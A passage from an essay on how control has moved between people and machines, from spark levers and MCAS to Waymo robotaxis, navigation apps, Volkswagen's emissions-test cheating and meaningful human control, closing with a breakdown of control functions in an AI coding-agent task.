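The case for letting the machine overrule the person is that some dangers develop faster than people can respond, and that people often respond badly. Emergency braking and stability control support this. The case against it rests on three problems, all of which the 737 MAX had: sensors fail, people cannot correct a machine whose behaviour they don't know about, and the law may hold them responsible for something they could not prevent.

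A simple rule of thumb helps to separate the cases. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile when

*p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm done by acting needlessly*.

If a crash is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should brake whenever the likelihood of a crash is more than about 2 per cent. If a needless stop in a loaded truck is a fifth as bad as a crash, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground can be as deadly as the stall it is meant to prevent, so the threshold there is 50 per cent. A computer cannot determine from one sensor whether the danger has reached that level. These ratios are invented, but they show why a braking system can tolerate errors that MCAS could not.

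The rule leaves out how long the person has to correct an error. A false stop by a car is over in seconds. MCAS activated repeatedly, so the pilots had time to act, but they did not know what was pushing the nose down. Clearer information and a stronger override would have helped them more than faster reactions. With the seat-belt interlock, everybody knew what it did, the driver had plenty of time, and wearing a belt was nearly always safer. The calculation favoured the interlock, but the public still would not accept it.

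Responsibility is harder to quantify. A truck driver whose brakes come on for no reason may have to explain the pile-up behind, and under the 2024 rule a car driver would have no switch to turn the system off beforehand. Removing the driver avoids this mismatch between responsibility and control. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in automated vehicles that have no manual controls. One reason, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that a passenger could press the pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system.

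## Does the history show a gradual handover of control?

A car without a brake pedal looks like the end of a handover that began with the spark lever. Telling the history that way involves three separate claims, and any one of them could fail while the others held:

- **Small steps:** machines took over a little at a time.
- **One direction:** control moved from people to machines and stayed there.
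- **A chain:** each step led to the next.

### Why the change looks gradual

Rowsome began his 1958 article on the Auto-Pilot by remarking that robots were "slowly taking over a driver's chores", most recently operating the accelerator pedal. He was half joking, but his readers had already seen the spark lever disappear and automatic gearboxes spread, so they could recognize the pattern.

Robohub's *The car in your driveway may be more autonomous than you think* (2014) covers the same history with more devices. For instance, early drivers also adjusted the mixture of air and fuel, which electronic fuel injection now does. Steering had changed least. The writer, Ioannis Erripis, thought it differed little in principle from the steering of a 1910 Ford and expected it to be the last function that computers would fully control.

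In *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* (2021), Marc Weber, a historian at the Computer History Museum in California, uses the conservationists' term "shifting baselines" to suggest why people underestimate how much has changed. A young fisherwoman thinks a small catch is normal because she never saw the big ones. Similarly, few people notice that telephone operators, bus conductors and fire stokers have gone. In his earlier history of self-guiding vehicles, Weber asked whether autonomy would arrive "so gradually we barely notice".

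Shifting baselines can explain why nobody notices a gradual change, but they can't show that a change was gradual, because later generations forget sudden changes too. Most of New York's lift attendants lost their jobs within thirteen years, and hardly anyone misses them now. Weber (2019) also gives evidence on the other side, writing in *Where to Next?* that computers had entered cars mostly as "adjuncts to an act of driving" that a young Henry Ford would have recognised.

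The SAE levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, strengthen the impression that control is handed over step by step. SAE International does not intend them as an order of introduction, but a Level 2 car still appears to be two steps above no automation and three below full automation.

### What moved, and how much at once

Each row of the table covers one task and shows who did each job before and after a change. P stands for a person, M for a machine and S for shared. A dash means there was no second controller to override, or no way to override it. An M under "Target" means the machine's makers, or the people who run the system, fixed the target in advance. The marks describe normal running and leave out watching for faults.

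| Task and change | Sensing | Deciding | Acting | Target | Overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill engine's speed: Watt's governor (1788) | P → M | P → M | P → M | P → P | – → P |
| Keeping an aircraft level: Sperry stabiliser (1914) | P → M | P → M | P → M | P → P | – → P |
| Spark timing: Hudson's weights and lever (by 1920) | P → S | P → S | P → S | P → S | – → P |
| Spark timing: Ford Model A to Model B (1932) | P → M | P → M | P → M | P → M | – → – |
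| Changing gear: synchromesh (1928) | P → S | P → S | P → S | P → P | – → – |
| Changing gear: synchromesh to Hydra-Matic (1939) | S → M | S → M | S → M | P → S | – → P |
| Stopping a lift at a floor: operatorless lift (1950) | P → M | P → M | P → M | P → P | – → P |
| Holding a car's speed: Auto-Pilot (1958) | P → M | P → M | P → M | P → P | – → P |
| Running a train between stations: Victoria line (1968) | P → M | P → M | P → M | S → M | M → S |
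| Wheel slip in hard braking: anti-lock brakes | P → M | P → M | P → S | P → M | – → M |
| Following distance: adaptive cruise control (1990s) | P → M | P → M | P → M | P → S | – → P |
| Motorway steering and speed: Level 2 systems | P → S | P → S | P → M | P → S | – → P |

In eight of the twelve rows, a single change gave the machine all of the sensing, deciding and acting. These jobs form one feedback loop, and a device that does only part of it still has to wait for a person to do the rest. Makers did sell or test partial systems. Teetor's first pedal measured the speed but needed the driver's leg to work the throttle, and Mitsubishi's 1991 laser only gave a warning. In both cases, the same company had a system that worked the throttle itself within ten years.

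The last two columns changed less. People still set the target alone in five rows and could override the machine in nine, counting the train. Anti-lock braking is the only row where the machine alone has the final say.

A single function often passed abruptly from driver to machine, but each function was a small part of driving. The change was slower still across all the cars on the road. In 2000, six decades after the Hydra-Matic, nearly a tenth of new American cars and light trucks still had a manual gearbox. The handover was therefore gradual for cars that people buy and drive themselves, but not for office lifts, where automation removed the attendant's whole job, or for Google's driverless car after the company gave up on sharing control with a driver.

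### Did control ever go back to people?

Weber wrote in 2021 that machine abilities had advanced unevenly but "in only one direction: up". Even as those abilities grow, people can decline to use them, or take a job back after a machine has done it for a while.

In his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacks three ideas that he calls myths. Hathaway's review, also titled *Our Robots, Ourselves*, describes them. The first is that technology progresses in a line from direct human work, through remote control, to full autonomy. The second is that machines replace human jobs one for one, and the third is that a robot can operate entirely on its own.

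Mindell's best case is the Apollo programme. According to a transcript on VoiceTube, he told an audience at Google that the engineers of Apollo's computer had expected its controls to have two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. Instead, the astronauts got many instruments and controls, and they took part in every landing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, he adds that Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than NASA's, mainly because their computers were less advanced. NASA's digital computers were flexible enough to give the crew a role.

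Undersea vehicles followed a similar course. MIT News' *Robots and us* reports that engineers expected fully automatic submersibles to come next, but better communications made it more useful to keep a person in touch with the vehicle. Mindell concludes that designers should aim for a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale, by which he means a flexible mixture of person and machine. Taken literally, level 5 is a computer that waits for approval before it acts, which would not work for an anti-lock brake.

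Mindell's examples show that not every technology naturally ends in full autonomy, but they don't show that none does. He told IEEE Spectrum that human judgement had tempered autonomy in each of the 30 to 40 examples in his book. But he drew heavily on spacecraft, submarines and aircraft, which have expert crews and are very expensive to lose. Choosing more examples like lifts and driverless metros, which ended up with nobody at the controls, would have suggested a different rule.

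Mindell's forecast for cars has also fared badly. In 2015 he expected driverless vehicles in places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and asked who had demonstrated one that was safer. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers on ordinary city streets and, by IIHS's count, crash less often than human drivers. They still work only within a limited operating domain, as he expected, but it is far larger than a campus.

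People have sometimes regained a choice or the power to overrule a machine, while the machine kept most of the routine work. Manual modes gave the choice of gear back to drivers who wanted it, and Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement within about a year. After two crashes, Boeing limited MCAS so that pilots could always counter it. But drivers with a manual mode still leave the clutches to the machine, and drivers did not go back to setting spark timing with a lever. In these cases, the claim that control moves only from people to machines therefore holds fairly well for routine sensing and acting, but poorly for the choice of target and the final say.

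### The human work that automation adds

Even where drivers lost their jobs for good, their replacement was not always a machine alone. In the MIT master's thesis *Driverless Dreams*, Stayton (2015) argues that popular accounts leave out the people who build, tend, repair and manage automatic machines.

The thesis describes a Ford engine plant near Cleveland in the 1950s, where 42 linked machines made 530 precise cuts and holes along 1,545 feet of line. Nobody touched the engine blocks by hand, but an operator stood at each machine. One worker said, "I don't do nothing but press those two buttons." Early industrial robots later failed to raise profits because they needed so many skilled people to keep them running. Engineers developed numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions, to replace skilled machinists. But the jobs that disappeared were mostly unskilled or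 semi-skilled, and programming the tools became a new trade.

James Bright of Harvard Business School had looked at the same question inside factories. In *Automation and Management* (1958), he reported on 13 advanced American production systems and ranked mechanisation on 17 levels:

| Levels | Who or what controls the work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A person, using bare hands, hand tools or power tools |
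| 5–8 | The machine, following a fixed pattern |
| 9–11 | The machine measures something, then signals or records it |
| 12–14 | The machine measures, then selects one of a few set responses |
| 15–17 | The machine measures and adjusts its own operation |

A level 16 machine corrects its performance while it is running. This fairly describes Watt's governor, so a device from 1788 would rank one level below the top. A level 17 machine anticipates what will be needed, as Rowsome could when driving toward a hill and the Auto-Pilot could not. Bright's levels rank kinds of control, and inventors did not reach them in numerical order. Automation was also uneven within the factories he studied. When he plotted every operation along a production line, he found highly automatic machines next to jobs that people still did by hand.

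Bright had expected automation to require more skilled workers. He found that the demands on operators rose over the lower levels of automation, as people learned to control more powerful tools, and then usually fell as machines controlled themselves. Some maintenance jobs became harder, but fewer than managers had predicted. Bainbridge's later argument, that operators need more skill when automation fails, doesn't contradict this, because Bright was mainly describing normal production. Bright's sample was small, and he had picked it for being advanced.

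Stayton's examples are strong evidence against the idea that a machine simply takes a person's place, but weaker evidence about whether the original operator kept any control. A lift attendant who lost the job in 1955 gained nothing from the new work of designing lift controllers, and according to Bright, the people who stayed at the machines often had less to decide. The table is also misleading if read too literally, because an M under "Target" usually leaves out the added work of an engineer or a manager.

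Stayton argues that nothing in the history supports the usual story, in which automation naturally moves towards completeness. He proposes two other ways to picture automation: supervisory control, and the study of "joint cognitive systems", which treats the person and machine as one system that engineers should design as a whole. His thesis and *Our Robots, Ourselves* are not independent sources, since Mindell, the book's author, was one of Stayton's two supervisors.

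### The road that was going to drive the car

The automated highway is the clearest case of an expected next step that never happened. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors' Futurama exhibit, which drew 28,000 visitors a day, showed a model of America in 1960. Curved barriers would keep cars in their lanes, and radio control would keep them apart. Drivers would steer to the motorway themselves, switch on the automatic system and relax until their exit.

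GM and the electronics company RCA began with a scale model in 1953. In 1958, according to Stayton, GM engineers drove a full-size Chevrolet around a mile-long test road with no hands on the wheel. An electric cable under the concrete carried alternating current, and coils on the car detected the changing magnetic field it created.

Two coils at the front are enough to steer the car. The field weakens with distance from the cable, so the coils give equal signals only when the car is centred. Suppose they are 20 cm to either side of the centreline and 20 cm above the cable. If the car drifts 5 cm to the right, the left coil is 25 cm from the cable and the right coil about 32 cm. If we ignore the angle at which the field meets the coils, the left signal is about 28 per cent stronger. The car then steers left until the signals match.

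Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016) quotes Vladimir Zworykin, the television pioneer at RCA, as saying that "control of automobiles should be done by the road". Circuits in the road would detect each car's speed and position, much like railway signalling, and send the car instructions. RCA expected all motorway driving to be automatic within a decade or two.

British researchers also had a cable-guided car, whose driver worked only the gears and pedals. According to a 1961 press report, Papers Past's *Test Of Robot Car*, scientists at their laboratory said "the next step" was a completely automatic car, with the driver as just another passenger.

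The promised automated highway did not arrive. GM and RCA worked on it for more than a decade before moving to more profitable projects, according to Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* (2017). At its second Futurama, in 1964, GM still promised automatic lanes, this time with an operator in a control tower who would steer and brake groups of cars. That would have moved control from the driver to another person as much as to a machine.

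The idea came back in 1991, when Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to develop "an automated highway and vehicle prototype", according to the Transportation Research Board's review of the programme. A Congressional report called the aim "hands-off, feet-off" driving. Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* reports that Marcia Lowe of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, objected early on to the cost of the wider smart-roads programme, on which the government expected to spend more than $40 billion over 20 years.

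In August 1997 more than 20 automated vehicles drove for four days on Interstate 15 in San Diego, in two lanes closed to other traffic. They "operated flawlessly", according to the Federal Highway Administration's *The Dream of an Automated Highway* (2007). The programme ended with that demonstration.

Four good days on closed lanes couldn't show that the system would work in rain, with old cars or beside ordinary traffic. But the larger problem was probably paying for it and getting everyone to adopt it. Weber blames the failure of the earlier plans on the massive public agreement they needed. An automated highway is useful only where an equipped car meets an equipped road:

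*share of driving automated = share of cars equipped × share of roads equipped*,

if both are spread evenly. With a tenth of cars and a tenth of roads equipped, only 1 per cent of driving could be automatic. The first buyer of an Auto-Pilot could use it the same day on any clear road.

### The devices that histories leave out

James Butler also built a self-steering car in the year the Auto-Pilot went on sale. It followed the crown of the road, the slight hump that lets rain run off, and hydraulic cylinders corrected the steering when the car drifted to one side. According to *1958 Self-Driving Car* (2018), a strong radio transmitter, such as the one in a passing police car, could still override the system.

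Engineers at MIT proposed the Commucar in 1964, according to Science News' *Self-driving cars are not a thing of the past*. People would drive the small electric car on ordinary streets, and it would run automatically at 60 mph on special roads, drawing power from a rail at the side. Three years later the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had a similar idea, the Urbmobile, which never reached the road, according to Popular Science's *Taking the Wheel* (2013).

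Histories of the car seldom mention these machines, and the omission makes all three claims look stronger. Many of the big leaps failed, so the surviving devices look like small steps. Leaving out devices that makers withdrew hides reversals. Any set of surviving devices also looks like a sequence when arranged by date. The table has the same bias because it includes only devices that went on sale or into service.

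### Did each step lead to the next?

Some automatic systems grew out of earlier ones. Earl Thompson worked on synchromesh before the Hydra-Matic automatic transmission, and stability control uses the valves and wheel sensors of anti-lock brakes. Adaptive cruise control added a distance sensor to a system that already worked the throttle. Each of these developments involved only a few steps within one part of the car. Cruise control did not depend on the spark advance, and the push-button lifts of the 1890s did not develop from lifts run by attendants.

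The driverless car developed from both ordinary cars and robotics. Ordinary cars supplied much of the throttle, brakes and steering that a computer can operate, and Google fitted its early system to Toyota and Lexus models. But the hardest part is making sense of a street, and the methods for that came mostly from robotics. Weber traces them to two experimental robots of the 1960s, Shakey and the Stanford Cart, which found their way through unfamiliar surroundings. In the 1980s the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns used cameras to guide a Mercedes van. DARPA, the American military's research agency, then ran races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 every entrant failed within a few miles, but a year later several crossed the Mojave Desert. Google hired many of the leading researchers.

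In general, the claim that each step in automation led to the next does not hold. Adaptive cruise control came before the driverless taxi and shares some parts with it, but did not lead to it the way anti-lock brakes led to stability control. The successful car devices all worked on existing roads and were useful to the first person who bought one. That may explain the order in which they arrived better than a step-by-step progression does.

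## Do people still choose the goals and destinations?

None of the devices that succeeded in cars chose the destination. A lift without an attendant still needs somebody to press a button, and a driverless taxi, though it does far more than any of these, still needs somebody to give it an address. On this view, SAE International's definition of the driving task leaves out destinations simply because people choose them.

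Automation can even give more choice of destination to people who had little. Ralph Teetor, who was blind, could travel by car only when somebody else drove. In the earliest story about self-driving cars that Weber could find, from 1935, old people cross the continent in their own cars and blind people travel safely for the first time. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the head of a San Diego foundation for older people praises driverless taxis for a similar reason. This is a company announcement, but someone who can't drive gains a good deal from a car that comes when called.

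SAE International's standard allows for one exception, in which no person picks the destination. Between rides, a taxi company's software decides where to send empty cars to charge or wait, based on goals the company chose.

Naming an address is also only part of controlling a goal. The person needs the machine to carry it out as they meant it, and to be able to change it midway. The driver of a Model T had all three kinds of control as long as the car kept running.

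### A taxi trip in late 2026

Waymo had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by early September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company sets the boundaries of the service area in each city. Waymo says that people who install the app outside a service area go on an email list.

Waymo usually expands where its robotaxis can take riders, but it can also cut back. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the October expansion let riders in Nashville go to the zoo and riders in San Diego go to La Jolla. In January 2026, riders in three areas could opt in to freeway routes, according to Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features*. By May, Waymo had halted highway rides while it improved how its cars handled construction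 zones.

Riders choose a destination within the service area, but the software decides exactly where the car stops. Waymo tells riders that its cars pick spots they can navigate well, which may mean a short walk. Riders can move the pin but may still have to walk. In a video clip covered by InsideEVs' *‘Completely Drove Straight Past Us’*, a customer complains that his car changed the pick-up point several times by itself and finally sent him round the block. This is one customer's complaint, and nobody was in danger.

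The software also plans the route. The app shows the route on a map before the trip, but the car may leave it to avoid a busy junction or because it missed a turn. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route, so a detour takes the rider more time but usually doesn't raise the fare.

During the trip, riders can change the destination or add a stop. They can also tap "Pull over", and the car then looks for a safe place to stop. Waymo's *In-car features* lets them use the screens, seats and windows but no other controls. The car can also pull over without being asked, or stop in the road, if its software determines that this is safest.

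These tools work better for a rider who has changed their mind than for one who is frightened. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* points out that nearly all of the tools are indirect. A passenger whose car is surrounded by aggressive people can call the police or Waymo's support staff, but can't drive the car away.

### The people at the other end of the line

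When the software cannot make sense of a situation, it can ask a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They answer questions from the cars but don't watch them continuously, and the software can reject their answers. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

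*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving vehicle companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Markey is a critic of the industry, and one error among millions of trips is little evidence of how common such errors are. But outsiders can't work out how much of the driving depends on people without the figures the companies withhold.

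Waymo can also end a trip early. In May 2026, it did so while Sam Schwartz, who had written a book about self-driving cars, was riding with his wife in San Francisco. Support told him to find another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". A spokesperson explained that the operations team had learned of "planned protest activity", according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short*. *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026) reports that the couple walked back to their hotel, although Schwartz's wife is disabled and has trouble walking far. Waymo refunded the fare.

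| Decision | Who makes it | What the rider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which places the service covers | Waymo, within what regulators allow | Travel some other way |
| Destination | The rider | Change it or add a stop |
| Exact pick-up and drop-off spot | The car's software | Move the pin, or walk |
| Route | The car's software | Add a stop along the way |
| Ending the trip early | The rider, the software or Waymo | Tap "Pull over" |
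| What to do in a confusing spot | The software, sometimes with remote advice | Call support |

Many of these limits are older than driverless cars, as railway timetables and card-controlled lifts show. Uber's *Pickup spots* says the company's app, which mostly sends human drivers, also blocks the pickup pin in some zones. Human taxi drivers turn people down too, so New York's rules forbid yellow-cab drivers to refuse a trip because of its destination within the city. Cities could write a similar rule for driverless taxis.

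Weber worries about rules that would restrict travel instead. He suggests that self-driving transport combined with digital payment could let governments control people's movements trip by trip, for instance to make public assembly harder. He allows that some restrictions would have wide support, such as keeping an abusive spouse away from a victim. Schwartz's ride shows that a company can already end a trip because of a protest, though nothing in the reports on it suggests that a government asked Waymo to do so.

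### A car its owner cannot drive

Although taxi passengers have never done the steering, limits on where a car can go matter more when it has no steering wheel. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox, an Amazon company, from parts of eight federal safety standards so that it could charge for rides in such a car. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox has to publish maps of where its cars run and can't sell the cars to the public, according to a Reuters report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Zoox gets regulatory approval for commercial deployment*.

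On 13 November 2026, Tesla began taking orders from invited customers for the Cybercab, a $29,990 two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is investigating whether the design meets federal standards. Private Cybercabs will run only in the areas of Texas and Florida that Tesla's own taxis serve, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). They also cannot be used without a subscription, which costs $299 a month.

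The buyer of a Model T depended on roads and petrol, but Ford had no say in where the car went after the sale. A Cybercab owner cannot take the car to visit a sister in Oklahoma until Tesla extends its map. The best defence of this limit is that nobody has to buy a Cybercab, and a car that covers only part of Texas may be well worth having for a household with a second car or for someone who cannot drive. That defence depends on ordinary cars remaining on sale and legal to drive.

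Governments could set some of the terms but have set few so far. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver. The agency's head told Reuters he expected the first such standards before the end of the Trump administration.

### The app that picks the road

Most drivers still steer, but many follow directions from a navigation app. They choose the destination, while the app's makers decide what counts as the best route. The app treats the roads as a network of links, gives each link an expected travel time, and searches for the route with the shortest total time.

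A navigation company can change which route its app recommends without the driver doing anything. In 2021 Google announced that Google Maps would, by default, suggest the route with the lowest carbon emissions when it took about as long as the fastest one. Drivers can switch this off. The default is probably a good one, but few people would have noticed if Google had picked a worse one.

Drivers don't always follow the routes their navigation apps suggest. For a 2019 study, Briane Paul Samson and Yasuyuki Sumi interviewed 17 drivers, most of them from the Philippines and Japan, and recorded their trips. The drivers took the app's route when they were in a hurry, but many otherwise preferred roads they knew. They ignored advice that led down unfamiliar streets or did not fit what they knew of the area. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and drivers in a strange city have no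 familiar roads to choose instead.

When enough drivers do follow the advice, it changes the traffic. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour travel between two towns. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A back road through a village takes

*8 + (cars using it / 50) minutes*.

An app that sends each driver the quickest way will keep sending cars down the back road until it is no faster than the main one. That happens at 600 cars an hour, when both roads take 20 minutes. The village gets all that traffic, and nobody arrives sooner than if the back road did not exist. If only 300 cars an hour used the back road, it would take 14 minutes and the average for all drivers would fall to 18.2 minutes, but each driver on the main road would then have a reason to switch.

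Each of the 1,000 drivers asked for the fastest route available at the time and got it, but the villagers had asked for something else. In 2016, engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled the roads of Los Angeles and found that wider use of routing apps moved traffic onto smaller streets. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of its streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through it.

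Navigation apps may also leave people less able to find their way without them. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers for a study published in 2020, and those who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate on their own. When 13 of the drivers were retested three years later, those who had used it more in between showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The follow-up group was very small, and the study could not assign people to use the apps or avoid them. In an earlier experiment at University College London, volunteers found their way through a simulated Soho. Activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports spatial memory, rose when they entered new streets, but not when they were following instructions. This is consistent with people not planning routes when they don't need to, which is not in itself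 a sign of harm.

The driver here mainly loses the ability to object to a route, because noticing that a route is odd takes a rough mental map of the city. A driver without one can still choose the destination, and may visit more places because they aren't afraid of getting lost.

Influence on the destination is harder to measure. Apps rank restaurants and hotels, and Waze sells advertisers branded pins on its map. The economist Raluca Ursu studied an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. Hotels higher up the list got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. This seems to me a limited kind of free choice, because people judged the hotels for themselves but the list affected which ones they considered.

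### Which people hold the goal?

The advertiser who pays for a pin on a map and the engineer who writes the ranking are both people with goals. Such goals can differ greatly from the owner's without the owner knowing, as they did with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

In September 2015, the EPA announced that Volkswagen cars sold in the United States as "clean diesel" had engine software that could recognise an emissions test. The software checked the speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on test rollers. The emissions controls worked fully only when these readings matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would emit 840 grams at the limit of 0.07 grams a mile, and more than 33 kilograms at 40 times the limit.

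About 11 million cars worldwide had Volkswagen's software for cheating on emissions tests. Their owners chose every destination but did not know that the software undermined one of their reasons for buying the car, low emissions. Engineers from West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

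People at Volkswagen wanted to sell diesels that would not otherwise have passed emissions tests, and the software did what they wanted. The case is therefore consistent with the claim that some person sets the goal, but it contradicts the stronger claim that the user does.

The historian David Noble had made a similar argument about factories in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine:

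- **Record-playback:** A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then repeated them.
- **Numerical control:** A programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers on punched tape. The machinist loaded the tape and watched.

Record-playback and numerical control both replaced the machinist's hands for every part after the first. With record-playback, the machinist still decided how to cut the metal and how fast, while numerical control moved those decisions to office staff. Industry chose numerical control, and Noble argued that managers liked it partly for that reason. In 1968 General Electric began a trial at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that gave operators of the new machines more responsibility. The company later ended the trial, which Noble blamed on managers' fear of losing authority.

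The usual objection to Noble is technical. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work on numerical control because it wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and no machinist could cut an accurate first copy for the machine to record. That explains why the Air Force needed numerical control, but not why shops that made simpler parts would adopt it too. Machinists lost their choice of method and their limited control over the pace of work, though they had never chosen which parts to make. Pace is itself a goal, and workers and managers often disagree about it.

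### When people adjust their wants

So far, somebody else has limited, nudged or ignored the user's goal, but the goal itself has stayed the same. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that the goal can change too. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People build a system to get something they want, come to depend on it, and then learn to want what the system is good at providing.

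Norman remarks in *Essays & Articles* that navigation systems quickly become essential. Cars did too. Once most households had one, builders put shops and houses where only drivers could easily reach them. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that when American cities added interstate highway, driving on it rose by about the same proportion. The new road did little to relieve congestion, because people and businesses drove more.

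A small experiment suggests that driverless cars might increase car travel. Mustapha Harb, Joan Walker and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate owning one. The chauffeurs could also run errands without the participants. The participants' cars travelled 83 per cent further than usual, and they made more long trips and more trips in the evening.

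More cheerfully, the retired people in the experiment may have already wanted to go out in the evening but disliked driving in the dark. If so, the chauffeur revealed their goals rather than changing them. The experiment can't show which happened, because it lasted a week and involved 13 people who knew the offer would end. Winner's argument is stronger when applied to changes over decades. A commuter who needs a car to reach work chose to drive, but earlier decisions about roads and housing had removed most of the alternatives.

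### Meaningful human control

When several people influence one trip, it would help to have a test for whether any of them is really in control. Campaigners and diplomats began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about weapons that select their own targets. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the phrase into two conditions, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility based on whether a person's way of deciding responds to reasons and is the person's own.

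**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies fails this test because it was detecting snow in the background. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

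**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold him or her responsible for it. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody meets both parts of the condition.

Schwartz's ride is a useful test of both conditions. On tracking, the car responded to a human reason, Waymo's wish to keep it away from a protest, and presumably it would have continued if the operations team had not heard of one. It did not respond to his wife's difficulty in walking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system must track. They would expect an automated car to follow society's traffic rules, not necessarily one driver's view of them, so a taxi that refuses to speed for a late passenger can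 still be under meaningful human control. People have to answer the moral question of whether Waymo's caution should outweigh a passenger's long walk before they can apply the test.

The tracing condition looks easier to satisfy. Waymo attributed the decision to its operations team, and somebody there could have understood both what the car would do and that riders might object. But Waymo gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether that person knew who was in the car.

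Tracing is harder in the school bus case. A remote assistant might answer quickly, believing the software will reject a bad answer, while the engineers who wrote the software trust the assistant to know the road. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be the same gap as the one between the programmers and the commanders.

Volkswagen's software probably passes. It responded closely to its makers' reasons, and some of them knew exactly what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept results like this. In their own example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and they count the attack as controlled and the commander as guilty. Their test is good at finding out whether someone can answer for a machine. It was never meant to show that the person using the machine gets what he or she wants, and for that the three powers have to be checked one by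 one:

| Person | Chooses the goal | Machine carries it out as meant | Can change it midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a navigation app | Yes | Usually, though the app's makers define the best route | Yes, by turning the wheel |
| Passenger with a human taxi driver | Yes, unless the driver refuses | Usually | Yes, by asking |
| Waymo passenger | Yes, within Waymo's map | Usually, though the software picks the kerb | Yes, through the app |
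| Cybercab owner | Yes, within Tesla's map and with a subscription | Usually, if it works like Tesla's taxis | Only through Tesla's software |
| Owner of a Volkswagen "clean diesel" | Yes, a cleaner car | No | No, because the owner didn't know |

Both the passenger and Waymo can change the plan at any point during a trip. Schwartz had chosen his destination, but somebody he never met ended the trip before he got there. A human driver who heard about the protest might also have stopped, but could have first asked whether Schwartz's wife was able to walk.

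## Does the pattern hold for AI agents?

With AI agents, as with cruise control, a person gives the task and a machine does the detailed work. A Waymo passenger enters an address, and the software works out the turns. Similarly, a programmer can ask an agent to fix a fault in a website, and the agent reads the code, plans a repair, makes the changes and tests them. Regular users of coding agents let them do more without asking first, just as passengers got used to lifts without attendants.

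The comparison could still mislead, because none of the older machines had to work out what its instructions meant.

### One coding task, function by function

Suppose a clinic texts patients two hours before each appointment. In June the receptionist notices that the texts are going out only one hour before, and the manager asks a coding agent to fix it. The texting program treats every time as Greenwich Mean Time, which is an hour behind British Summer Time, so a text due at 8:00 goes out at 9:00.

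| Control function | In this task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reading the code and the message log, running tests | The agent, after the receptionist spots the fault |
| Deciding | Finding the cause and choosing a repair | Mostly the agent |
| Acting | Editing files and running commands | The agent |
| Setting the target | Saying when messages should arrive | The manager, with the agent filling in details |
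| Overriding | Refusing a command, interrupting, undoing the changes | The manager |

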